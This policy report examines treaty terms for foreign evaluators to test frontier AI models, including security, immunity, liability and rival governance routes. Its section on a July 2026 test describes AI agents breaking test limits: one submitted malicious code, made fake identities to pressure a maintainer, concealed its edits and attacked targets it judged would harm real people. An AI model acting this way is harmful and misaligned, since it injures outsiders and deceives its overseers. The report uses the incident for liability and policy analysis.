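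These risks grow with the number of visitors. Suppose each team has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious leak, independently of the others. With twenty teams, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If 190 countries each sent a team, the chance would be about 85 per cent. A treaty as widely accepted as the Vienna Convention would create a serious security risk if every party could send its own evaluators.

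The legal remedies for a leak are not very reassuring. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff see confidential material only if they need it, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The general duty not to disclose confidential information continues after that. The Director-General can discipline staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. But the OPCW is not liable for the damage. While states were preparing to set up the organization, its Preparatory Commission still listed compensation for such losses as a question to discuss, though compensation would not make stolen model weights secret again.

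Immunity makes the problem worse. If evaluators' papers and records were protected like a diplomat's, guards could not read the ones taken out of the building. This is tolerable at a chemical plant, where a notebook holds only information about the plant, but a small drive taken from an AI company might contain the model itself.

### Testing without taking anything away

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would remove most of the danger from stolen weights. Evaluators could work in the developer's building, on machines the developer supplies, without their own storage devices. They would take out only notes that both sides had checked. The OPCW has a similar rule that lets plans and photographs inspectors need for only one site stay locked up there.

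Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of an auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to attack their systems. This is a fair response to the claim that outsiders can never see anything sensitive, but it is weaker for government evaluators, because a company can sue an accounting firm, while a foreign official may have immunity.

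Remote testing is less risky for the developer. The developer runs the model, and evaluators send questions and receive answers through a secure connection. With the right interface, they can also study the model's internal workings remotely. The developer can record each request and cut off anyone who seems to be collecting answers to train a copy.

However, the developer can then see the tests. A government may not want to send an American company a test based on weaknesses in its own military networks, and the company could train its next model to do well on the questions. Brundage and colleagues mention the alternative of having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and report only its analysis. The evaluators would have to trust that system, which is a drawback when their purpose is to check whether AI can be trusted.

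Joint teams reduce the number of people who see anything. In the illustration above, replacing twenty teams with one would cut the risk from 18 per cent to 1 per cent, provided that the twenty governments received only conclusions and not the raw material. The chemical treaty excludes nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from a challenge inspection team, though the requesting state can send an observer. For AI, it would make more sense to include the host's own evaluators, because they know the developer and the host would trust the team more. AISI and its American counterpart worked together like this in 2024.

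None of these methods deals properly with unpatched software flaws, because the test result is itself the dangerous information. A treaty could require evaluators to report each flaw at once to the software's maker and the host state, and to keep it from their own intelligence services. The host could not reliably check that they had complied, but a foreign government has just as little assurance about what the host's agencies do with flaws they find first.

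The secret also won't last long, because the best models with published weights are only months behind closed ones at cyber tasks. Ordinary criminals may be able to find a flaw next year that only the newest model can find today, and everyone benefits if defenders hear of it before then.

Host states therefore have a strong case against handing over weights or letting every government send its own team, but a much weaker one against letting a small, vetted team test a model on the developer's own machines. The remaining risk is that a foreign government will keep the flaws it learns about to itself, which depends more on which government is involved than on how the treaty is drafted.

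### The national-security exception

When the United States joined the chemical and nuclear inspection systems, it kept a way to refuse access. The chemical treaty lets an inspected state control what inspectors see to protect national security. A 1998 American law goes further and allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The American version of the nuclear Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national-security significance. Washington would almost certainly want a similar clause in a treaty on AI models.

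Such a clause may seldom matter in the chemical industry, since most companies that make solvents or pesticides have little to do with defence. But it could cover nearly everything foreign evaluators want to see in a frontier model, because the model's hacking ability is both their reason to test it and the host's reason to keep it secret.

Drafters could let the host delay access but not refuse it. For instance, the host might get two weeks alone with a model before the joint team arrived, and the developer would postpone the release if necessary. A clause like this could have accommodated the White House's request in September 2026 to test new models before AISI did. The treaty could also require a host that withheld some access for longer to provide a substitute, such as its own evaluators' full results. The chemical treaty similarly requires a state that gives less than full access to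 make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion another way.

A host acting in bad faith could still misuse the clause, and a ruling against the host might come after the model's release. A deadline would at least make the breach obvious on the day it was missed.

### When anyone can download the model

Most of these arrangements are unnecessary for a model with published weights, because evaluators can download it. American export rules also generally do not restrict published software and technology.

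If a treaty required states only to make models available for testing, China could largely comply through the weights that several of its developers already publish, while the United States would have to force its companies to admit foreign testers. American negotiators would presumably object to this imbalance. The treaty might even encourage the wrong behaviour, because a developer could publish its weights to avoid troublesome foreign visits.

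Access before release is arguably more important for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. A treaty could therefore require a longer testing period before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access to a closed model.

That would still not cover modified versions made by other people. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further and remove its safeguards, then publish the result from a country that never joined the treaty. Evaluators can examine these versions as easily as the original, but no host state can promise them access before publication.

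## Which clauses of the Vienna Convention could be reused?

The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty took their inspectors' immunities from the 1961 Convention but wrote their own rules on access. Those immunities are the part of the Convention that fits AI models worst. Its rules on who may come, whom they deal with and what they may send home are more useful, although most of them need changes. In the table, "usable" means that drafters could copy the rule and change little more than the nouns.

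| Provision | What it does | Nearest equivalent for AI models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Ties privileges to the work of the mission | Access limited to what a stated question requires | Usable |
| Article 2 | Makes relations and missions depend on mutual consent | The host agrees to each visit | Unsuitable for the basic right |
| Article 9 | Lets the receiving state refuse a named person without reasons | The host rejects a named evaluator | Usable with changes |
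| Article 10 | Requires notice of staff appointments, arrivals and departures | A register of everyone with a login | Usable with changes |
| Article 24 | Makes archives inviolable everywhere | Protection for evaluators' notes and results | Usable with changes |
| Article 27 | Protects messages between the mission and its government | A secure way to report findings | Usable with changes, without the bag |
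| Articles 29 and 31 | Protect diplomats from arrest and nearly all lawsuits | The same for evaluators | Unsuitable |
| Article 37 | Gives junior staff less immunity | Protection that varies with the act, not the rank | Usable with changes |
| Article 32 | Lets the sending state waive immunity | A duty to waive in some cases | Usable with changes |
| Article 41 | Requires respect for local law and a single official channel | The same, with an exception for promised access | Usable with changes |
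| Article 47 | Bars discrimination but allows better terms by agreement | A minimum that allies can exceed | Usable |
| Optional protocol | Sends disputes to the International Court of Justice | A much faster panel | Unsuitable as it stands |

### Purpose and consent

In the 1961 treaty, the preamble's statement of purpose mostly guides interpretation, because the articles list the privileges. An access treaty could instead use its statement of purpose as a rule for deciding what evaluators may access. For example, evaluators testing whether a model can write exploits would get what they need for that test, but would have no right to the developer's training recipe.

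An evaluator's job resembles only one of the embassy functions in Article 3, that of finding out by lawful means what is happening in the receiving state and reporting home. Evaluators don't negotiate or represent their country, so they don't need the protections meant to preserve a representative's dignity.

Article 2 would defeat the purpose of an access treaty. It requires mutual consent for embassies, so no country has a right to one in another, and an equivalent clause would leave the host free to decide whom to admit, as it is now. States would instead have to consent once, at ratification, to access to every model the treaty covered. They could still decide case by case on extras, such as a separate visit by one country's team after a joint team had finished.

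### Who may come

Under Article 10, a mission tells the foreign ministry who has joined its staff, who has arrived and who has left for good. Prior notice is required only "where possible". For evaluators, prior notice would have to be compulsory and include people who only log in from home. Notice of departure would matter more than it does for an embassy, because the developer could use it to close the person's account.

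Article 9 lets a host refuse a named person without giving reasons, and a host that suspects an evaluator of working for a spy agency would want the same right. But a host could use up all the time before a release by rejecting one evaluator after another, whereas an embassy can manage for months with a post unfilled. The host should therefore object in advance, to names on a standing list, and if it objects later, a replacement should be able to start at once.

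Some less famous provisions of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* may be more useful. Article 7 lets a receiving state ask for the names of military attachés in advance, for its approval, and a host would want a similar power over evaluators. Article 11 lets it refuse a whole category of officials, provided it treats all countries alike. A host could use a similar rule to bar serving intelligence officers from every team. Article 6 lets several states share one ambassador if the receiving state doesn't object, which is a modest precedent for a joint team.

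### What evaluators may keep and send home

Evaluators need some protection for their papers. Otherwise a host state could seize a report that embarrassed one of its companies, or read the tests and pass them to the developer. As Denza explains, Article 24 prevents the receiving state from inspecting a mission's archives or allowing their use in court, even when the archives are outside the mission's building.

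The Convention's protection of embassy archives would need adapting, because those archives mostly contain the embassy's own government's secrets, while an evaluator's files would also contain the developer's. A workable rule would protect the evaluators' questions, analysis and conclusions, and leave the developer in control of everything it had supplied. It would also need an exception for accidents, because the test logs may be the only record of what a model did to someone outside the test.

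Denza considers secure communication probably the most essential diplomatic immunity. For evaluators, the equivalent is a right to send their conclusions home without the host or the developer editing them. The Convention's absolute ban on opening or detaining the diplomatic bag would go too far, since a sealed package could hold a copy of the model. A size limit on encrypted messages would help, because a frontier model's weights are far larger than a written report, but it would not stop someone from sending a short description of a training method.

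### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs.

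In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, worked with the hosting platform GitHub to clean up, and found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

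AISI is clearly partly responsible. It chose the open internet connection and had no live monitoring designed for the test. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the technical report, notes that the agents were not explicitly told what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

The faulty prompt doesn't explain everything, because in some runs the agent broke out of the task even though it had what it needed to solve it properly. The model also made a large difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent), one of 35 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 runs for the other five models. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between models. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent,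 because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and weaker models may have been unable to try anything similar.

AISI's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. AISI has an interest in this question, because attributing fault to the model makes AISI look less responsible. AISI planned an independent review by METR, and Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day.

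### Why full immunity would be wrong

Suppose British evaluators had run the same test as diplomats visiting a developer in San Francisco. American police could not have arrested them, and the software's maintainer could not have sued them in American courts. Article 31 also excuses diplomats from giving evidence, so nobody could have made them explain how they had set up the test. Their logs would have been inviolable. Under Article 39, their immunity for official acts would have continued after they went home. Article 31 would have let the maintainer try the British courts, but that would be difficult for someone who maintains free software. The United States could have expelled the evaluators, but this would not have helped anyone they had harmed.

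The lower grade of immunity that Article 37 gives junior embassy staff would suit evaluators poorly, because it allows civil claims only for acts outside their duties. An embassy translator is unlikely to injure a stranger by translating, but an evaluator's most dangerous act is the test itself, so the same rule would protect evaluators when outsiders most need a remedy. Rank is also a poor guide to how much immunity someone should have, since the person who connects a test to the internet may well be the most junior technician on the team.

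Evaluators need protection from a developer that might sue over an unwelcome report, and from a host that might charge them with hacking for attacks they had permission to simulate. A treaty could protect them for what they write in their findings and what they do under a test plan the host has approved, but not for harm outside the test. Honest evaluators would still have little to fear from American prosecutors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

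AISI ran the actual July test in its own research environment, without a visit, so diplomatic immunity, which applies in the country where a diplomat serves, would have been irrelevant. An American victim would instead have faced the British state's immunity from lawsuits. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a US appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. Remote testing protects the developer's secrets better than a visit does, but it could leave people harmed by a test with no practical way to sue. A treaty would have to deal with damage from a test wherever the evaluators were.

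### Who should pay

Domestic law offers little guidance so far. Stanciuc describes it as unclear whether a model's developer or the business that used the model is to blame when an agent goes rogue. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that the law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

Nobody has yet tested the question properly in court. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, its head, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but did not plan to sue at that time. The facts also vary considerably between cases. Anthropic traced four other incidents to tests built by a single outside partner. In those tests, Claude had been told that it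 had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it, whereas the connection in AISI's test was deliberate.

The best treaty rule would probably make the state whose evaluators ran the test pay for damage to outsiders, regardless of fault. The evaluators control the test environment, and a victim cannot tell from outside whether the prompt or the model caused the harm. AISI (2026) itself now holds that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how models behave. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, the launching state similarly pays for damage on the ground without proof of fault.

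The paying state should be able to recover part of what it paid from a developer that knew of a dangerous tendency and concealed it. Otherwise a developer could hand over a model it had reason to distrust and leave the evaluators to pay for the damage. Two American proposals would place more of the liability on developers from the start. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If Trahan's draft became law, a developer might refuse to switch off its filters for a foreign evaluator unless the evaluator's government promised to cover any claims.

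Under strict liability, evaluators might run less risky tests, and governments would then learn less about the worst a model can do. A poor country might run none for fear of being held liable, though a joint team with a shared insurance fund would reduce that problem. The weaker testing seems tolerable, since AISI is already building live monitoring and finer controls on internet access without a treaty.

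### Waiver, local law, better terms and disputes

Under Article 32, only the sending state can waive immunity, and it must do so expressly. A waiver for a civil case does not cover enforcement of the judgment, which needs a second waiver. If an evaluator's test caused damage, the state that sent the evaluator would decide whether to waive immunity, so a treaty should oblige it to do so when a claim or investigation could not otherwise go ahead. Article 32's rule on counterclaims could be reused unchanged. A diplomat who sues cannot claim immunity from a directly related counterclaim, so an evaluator who sued a developer over missing access could not claim immunity from a counterclaim over a related leak.

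Article 41 requires diplomats to respect local law "without prejudice" to their privileges. An access treaty would need an equivalent exception, or the host state could override its promise of access with an export rule like the one of June 2026. The treaty would also have to specify whose law applies when an evaluator in London uses a server in California and causes damage in a third country.

The same article requires all official business to go through the foreign ministry or another agreed ministry, a rule well worth copying. In 2026, a foreign government that wanted access might have had to deal with the developer, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and approval from one did not bind the others.

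Article 47 would let the United States give AISI more access than the minimum, as it does now. Its other exception lets a state apply a rule as narrowly as its partner does, which would be of little use to countries without a developer.

The convention's optional protocol on disputes is too slow for a treaty on AI models. The International Court of Justice took almost six months to reach its final judgment in the Tehran hostage case, although Iran did not appear, and a developer could launch its next model in that time. The protocol also binds only the states that belong to it, and they can leave. The United States relied on it in 1979 but withdrew in 2018, after Palestine had used it to sue over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem.

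### Six illustrative clauses

The clauses below are an illustration of how the reusable parts might fit together. No government has proposed them.

1. **Purpose.** Evaluators receive the access and protection they need to answer a stated question about what a model can do or how it behaves, and no more.
2. **Request.** A developer gives the host's designated office 42 days' notice before releasing a frontier model, or a significantly changed version, to anyone except the host government. Any party, alone or in a joint team, may then request access for evaluators on a list the host has already approved. If the office does not answer within five days, it has agreed.
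3. **Delay.** The host may keep the model to itself for the first 14 days in order to secure its own systems. The evaluators have the remaining 28.
4. **Substitute access.** A host may withhold more only because of a specific danger to national security or because the evaluators' test environment is unsafe. It gives its reasons in writing. Within three days it also supplies its own evaluators' full results on the stated question, or lets the foreign team direct tests that the developer's staff run.
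5. **Protection and liability.** Nobody may arrest, search or sue evaluators over their findings or over acts within an approved test plan. The requesting state pays for damage its tests cause to outsiders and opens the relevant logs to investigators. It may recover a share from a developer that concealed a known danger.
6. **Review.** Three experts, whom the parties have chosen in advance, rule on any dispute within seven days. The developer does not release the model until they have ruled.

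The rule on silence resembles one in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. That treaty lets certain training runs go ahead if an international agency has not responded within 30 days. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, and states' only recourse is to appeal if the delay is excessive. If a host could extend its deadline in the same way, it could postpone access until the model was on sale, so clause 3 has a fixed limit.

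### The September 2026 dispute under these clauses

Suppose Britain and the United States had both joined such a treaty and passed laws to implement it, which is a large assumption. The launch dates in September 2026 would then have led to this timetable.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date for the developer's notice | 21 July | 11 August |
| End of the host's 14 days | 4 August | 25 August |
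| End of the evaluators' 28 days, and release | 1 September | 22 September |

Under a treaty that covered a "significantly changed version" of a model, Anthropic could not have released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations on 1 September without first giving AISI a chance to test it. A treaty that covered only new models might have left it out because it was numbered as an update.

AISI would have been due to receive Mythos 5.1 on 4 August, the same day it published its report on the July incident. A week earlier, it had cut its staff's access to the most capable models. The American government would therefore have had a good argument under clause 4 that AISI's test environment was unsafe. AISI did not announce its tighter security until 1 October, though it had evidently resumed testing before then, since it examined GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in September. Even so, AISI would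 most likely have tested Mythos 5.1 by directing tests on Anthropic's machines. That would have been better than no access, and Britain would have had a written reason to respond to. In reality, neither Anthropic nor the White House cited the incident.

The reason the White House gave, securing American systems first, would have given it 14 days under clause 3. The other reason Stan reports, that the companies were American, would not have been valid under any clause. For the models released on 22 September, the host's period would have ended on 25 August, so only a specific danger would have justified a request to hold them back in September.

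If Britain had complained on 25 September, the day after the news broke, the experts would have ruled by 2 October. According to The Straits Times, the White House's reversal became public on 11 October, so review would have saved Britain only about nine days. A country without a minister who could win over the White House would have gained far more, because its complaint would have gone to the same experts under the same deadline.

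Substitute access would probably have changed less. Britain most wanted the results on hacking, and the American government classifies even its process for deciding which models are dangerous enough to cover. Officials might have sent a summary and called it full results. The experts could have ruled against them, but only after arguing about documents they might not have been cleared to read.

British companies would still have had to wait for Mythos 5.1, because the clauses apply to evaluators and not to cyber defenders. The treaty also would not have stopped an official from phoning a developer. A domestic law would have given the developer a reason to refuse the official, but a developer that depends on the government's goodwill might still have found a technical problem that kept AISI out for a month.

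American negotiators might never have accepted the 42 days. The June executive order gives the government a head start of up to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. With 14 days' notice, the time clause 3 reserves for the host would have taken up the whole period, and AISI would have received Mythos 5.1 on the day of its release.

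## Would a treaty, a smaller club or shared standards work better?

A rule giving foreign evaluators 28 days with each new model would have little effect unless the United States accepted it. Most of the plans that governments, companies and researchers have proposed since 2025 treat access as one part of a larger AI safety programme. Their sponsors disagree about whether to start with a treaty, a political promise, a small group of allies, technical standards or domestic law. An agreement among the few governments that already test frontier models would probably give evaluators access soonest, but it would also be the easiest to close to other countries.

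### A convention for everyone

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named a convention on AI safety as one of five approaches that Britain may need to combine. It also began collecting evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The committee is worried about jurisdiction, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models outside the reach of British law. AISI's voluntary arrangements also don't oblige anyone to act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

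In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway had been more specific in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to make testing before release mandatory and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They also wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, support verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Leaders or ministers from twenty countries, including Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa, were on the list that day, as was the president of the European Commission.

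The wording is odd because a test that a company imposes on itself stops being mandatory if the company changes its mind. "Sufficient access" is also vague, though it is at least tied to a purpose.

A convention could bind every state that hosts a developer, now or in future, and give countries without one a say in the terms. Many of those countries seem to want a say. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), from Global Issues, reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief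 Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported only that he urged states to begin discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press states to do either.

This route lacks the hosts, since neither the United States nor China was on the Finnish list. Chatham House, a London think tank, raised the possibility in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global rules will become politically feasible only in a crisis. Nuclear inspection fits that view, since governments widened inspectors' rights only after they discovered how much Iraq had hidden. Even then, they took six years to adopt the new protocol.

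Advocates of a convention can reply that someone has to write the text before a crisis comes. Harvard's 1932 draft convention on diplomats bound nobody but influenced later drafters. Governments writing a treaty in a panic would probably concentrate on stopping dangerous models and leave routine visits for later.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would try to get the G20 to agree in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

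- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts covers access. Burnham told MPs that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne. An embedded evaluator would be more like a resident ambassador than a delegation on a two-week visit, and would know about a new model long before the company set a release date. The company would presumably worry about everything else the evaluator saw. Burnham also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

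A compact is attractive because it involves both the United States and China, and because leaders can agree to it without legislative ratification. Burnham described the four principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", borrowing the word from President Trump.

But leaders can also agree to very little. Nine governments, including Britain's, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives AISI less than a week with a new model could therefore keep that promise without giving it more time.

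The declaration's text was apparently still changing when leaders signed it on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, and its urgent priorities cover transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version, dated a day later, names three more governments and adds verification to the priorities. Officials can evidently improve a political text within a day, which suggests they could also weaken one that quickly.

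A compact could still be worth having if it included commitments that outsiders could check. For example, each host government might report every year which foreign evaluators had tested which models before release, and for how many days. The compact need not be a formal treaty. Britain and the United States agreed without one in April 2024 to test models together, and they published a joint evaluation seven months later.

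The harder problem is that the G20 works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would both have to accept the compact's terms. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) presents the G20 presidency as a chance for Britain to lead, but only if both agree. The last agreement of this kind that Trump backed was with AI executives in September and focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

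### A club of allies

A smaller club would need fewer governments to agree. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that the board would evaluate models before release. The prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate financial rules.

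*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, also presents finance as a good model. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. They didn't need a treaty, because members of the Financial Stability Board write its recommendations into their own rules. However, every member had just been through the same crisis and had its own banks to supervise, whereas most of the leading AI developers in the G7 are in one country.

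With the United States as a member, the club could send one team for all its members, which would greatly reduce the burden on the main host. Seven governments that already share intelligence and military plans would also find it easier to agree on whom to vet.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. A club of these countries without the United States could pool evaluators and agree on what to ask of companies, but it couldn't make Washington allow anyone access to American models.

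Either club would exclude most countries. Stauffacher cites a UN finding from 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international AI initiatives. A G7 board would be another initiative that excludes them. Its supporters can answer that a small membership is partly a security measure, since every additional team is another possible source of leaks, and that other countries could still receive the results.

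### Standards before law

In a RUSI commentary on access, Louise Marie Hurel proposes starting with shared standards. Governments, companies and evaluators would agree on common terms for types of access and publish their criteria for reviewing a model and for calling someone a trusted partner. Evaluators would get the access their task requires, for a limited time, in line with ordinary security principles. These standards would raise awkward questions about the June executive order, such as whether a cyber review needs a 30-day head start or whether 30 days was just the period that could be negotiated.

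Mutual recognition goes a step further, with one country accepting a test done by another country's approved body instead of repeating it. If France accepted AISI's results on a new model, the developer would host one visit instead of two. Stauffacher favours mutual recognition and thinks states and developers have a practical reason to want it, because incompatible rules are expensive.

Hurel raises the objection that standards bodies often move more slowly than governments acting in the name of security. In June, for example, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users three days after Fable 5's launch. Hurel therefore proposes settling the vocabulary, the published criteria and some minimum disclosure rules now, and leaving formal standards for later.

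The tests themselves are also immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites AISI's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Rewording a prompt can significantly change the result, so a country that accepted someone else's pass result might be relying on a quirk of the test. Governments would do better to recognise each other's testing methods and share their logs than to recognise certificates.

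OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes international standards, common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, reports that safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through CAISI. The US government might well support this. But foreign evaluators would then be working to standards coordinated by CAISI, the host country's own evaluator, and first drafted by OpenAI, one of the companies they test.

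Standards suit private auditors better than most of the alternatives, because they can define what any qualified body needs, whoever employs it. But they don't give anyone access, and no technical standard would have stopped the June directive. At best, developers might copy Microsoft's 2025 promise to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A standard contract for evaluators could include a similar promise.

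### Access as a condition of sale

Drug companies show their trial results to foreign medicines regulators because otherwise they can't sell the drug, and they do this without any treaty on access to drugs. Business Quarter reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had a similar arrangement in mind in December, when she compared independent testing of AI to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She wanted the testing to cover open-weight models too.

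According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, although Burnham has kept open the option of acting before the talks end.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, fears that a country acting alone could lose access to the models it needs, and that fear is hard to dismiss. The European Union's experience is a partial test of this. The EU has been able to enforce its access powers since August, and there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has stopped selling there, though ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has struggled to get restricted models. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so a company that accepts European rules might not accept British ones.

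Since Reynolds objects to acting alone, Parliament could pass a law that takes effect only when several other countries have passed similar ones. A developer could not then single out Britain for punishment, and the US government would have to threaten the whole group. Without such a condition, every middle power can give Reynolds's reason for waiting, and none will act. The drafting would be useful even if the other countries held back, because Britain would need a statute anyway to carry out an access treaty.

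Even a joint law would, like the AI Act, have little power over models that developers do not offer in those markets, and the US government could still forbid exports.

### A treaty about much more than access

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would include access to models, since nobody can audit a model without it.

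If the United States and China both joined, this would give each host state some assurance that the other was observing the same limits, which a treaty on access alone would not do. In return, each might accept a few foreign visitors.

Researchers disagree widely about where the limits should start. In the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold is 10²¹ operations and several others are between 10²³ and 10²⁵. Stauffacher suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, together with evidence of what the model can do. The highest of these figures is a million times the lowest. Any number would also go out of date as developers learned to train equally good models with less computation. One proposal would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise it, and other researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months.

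This route would require the most from the United States. President Trump is unlikely to let a network of foreign institutes halt an American training run. If evaluators could pause training, developers might also become as wary of them as they are of the EU's AI Office.

Supporters could begin with a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the difficult limits to later agreements. Governments did this for the ozone layer in 1985, when they adopted another Vienna Convention that committed them to little beyond cooperation. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. An agreement on access might come fairly early in such a series, because it would burden a host less than a limit on training.

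A wide treaty also leaves more room for trades. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power. Stauffacher doubts that most countries will accept binding rules on extreme risks without an offer of this kind. "Access" here means using AI, which many governments want more than inspecting it.

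### The six routes compared

The speeds in the table are rough estimates of the time to a first working arrangement.

| Route | Speed | United States and China | Legal force | Private auditors | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convention | Four years or more | Neither has backed the Finnish call | Binds the states that join | Only if the text includes them | Slow, apart from annexes |
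| Manchester Compact | About a year | Both are in the G20, and either could block it | None | Possibly, as "independent experts" | Easy |
| Club of allies | Months to a year | The US perhaps, China no | Probably none | Probably not at first | Easy with few members |
| Shared standards | Months for common terms, years for formal standards | The US likely if it leads, China uncertain | None until laws or contracts adopt them | Good | Fairly easy |
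| National or EU law | Already in force in the EU, a year or more elsewhere | Needs neither, though the US can block exports | Binds companies that sell there | Yes, if the law lets officials appoint them | Moderate |
| Wider safety treaty | Longest, unless a crisis speeds it up | Needs both | Binds the states that join | Central to the design | Regular reviews of thresholds |

The more an international agreement would bind the United States, the less likely the United States is to join it. Domestic law partly avoids this problem because it binds the companies directly, but only until the US government intervenes.

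### How many models would each route miss?

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. At that rate, one company would release about four such models a year.

The Vienna Convention took a little over eleven years to go from the General Assembly's request in December 1952 to entry into force in April 1964. The conference in Vienna took six weeks of that, which is half the twelve-week gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a developer kept releasing models every twelve weeks, it would release about fifty in the time the whole process took. States could skip the preparatory drafting and go straight to a conference, but the Convention still took over four years to enter into force after the December 1959 decision to hold one. The developer would release about nineteen models in that time.

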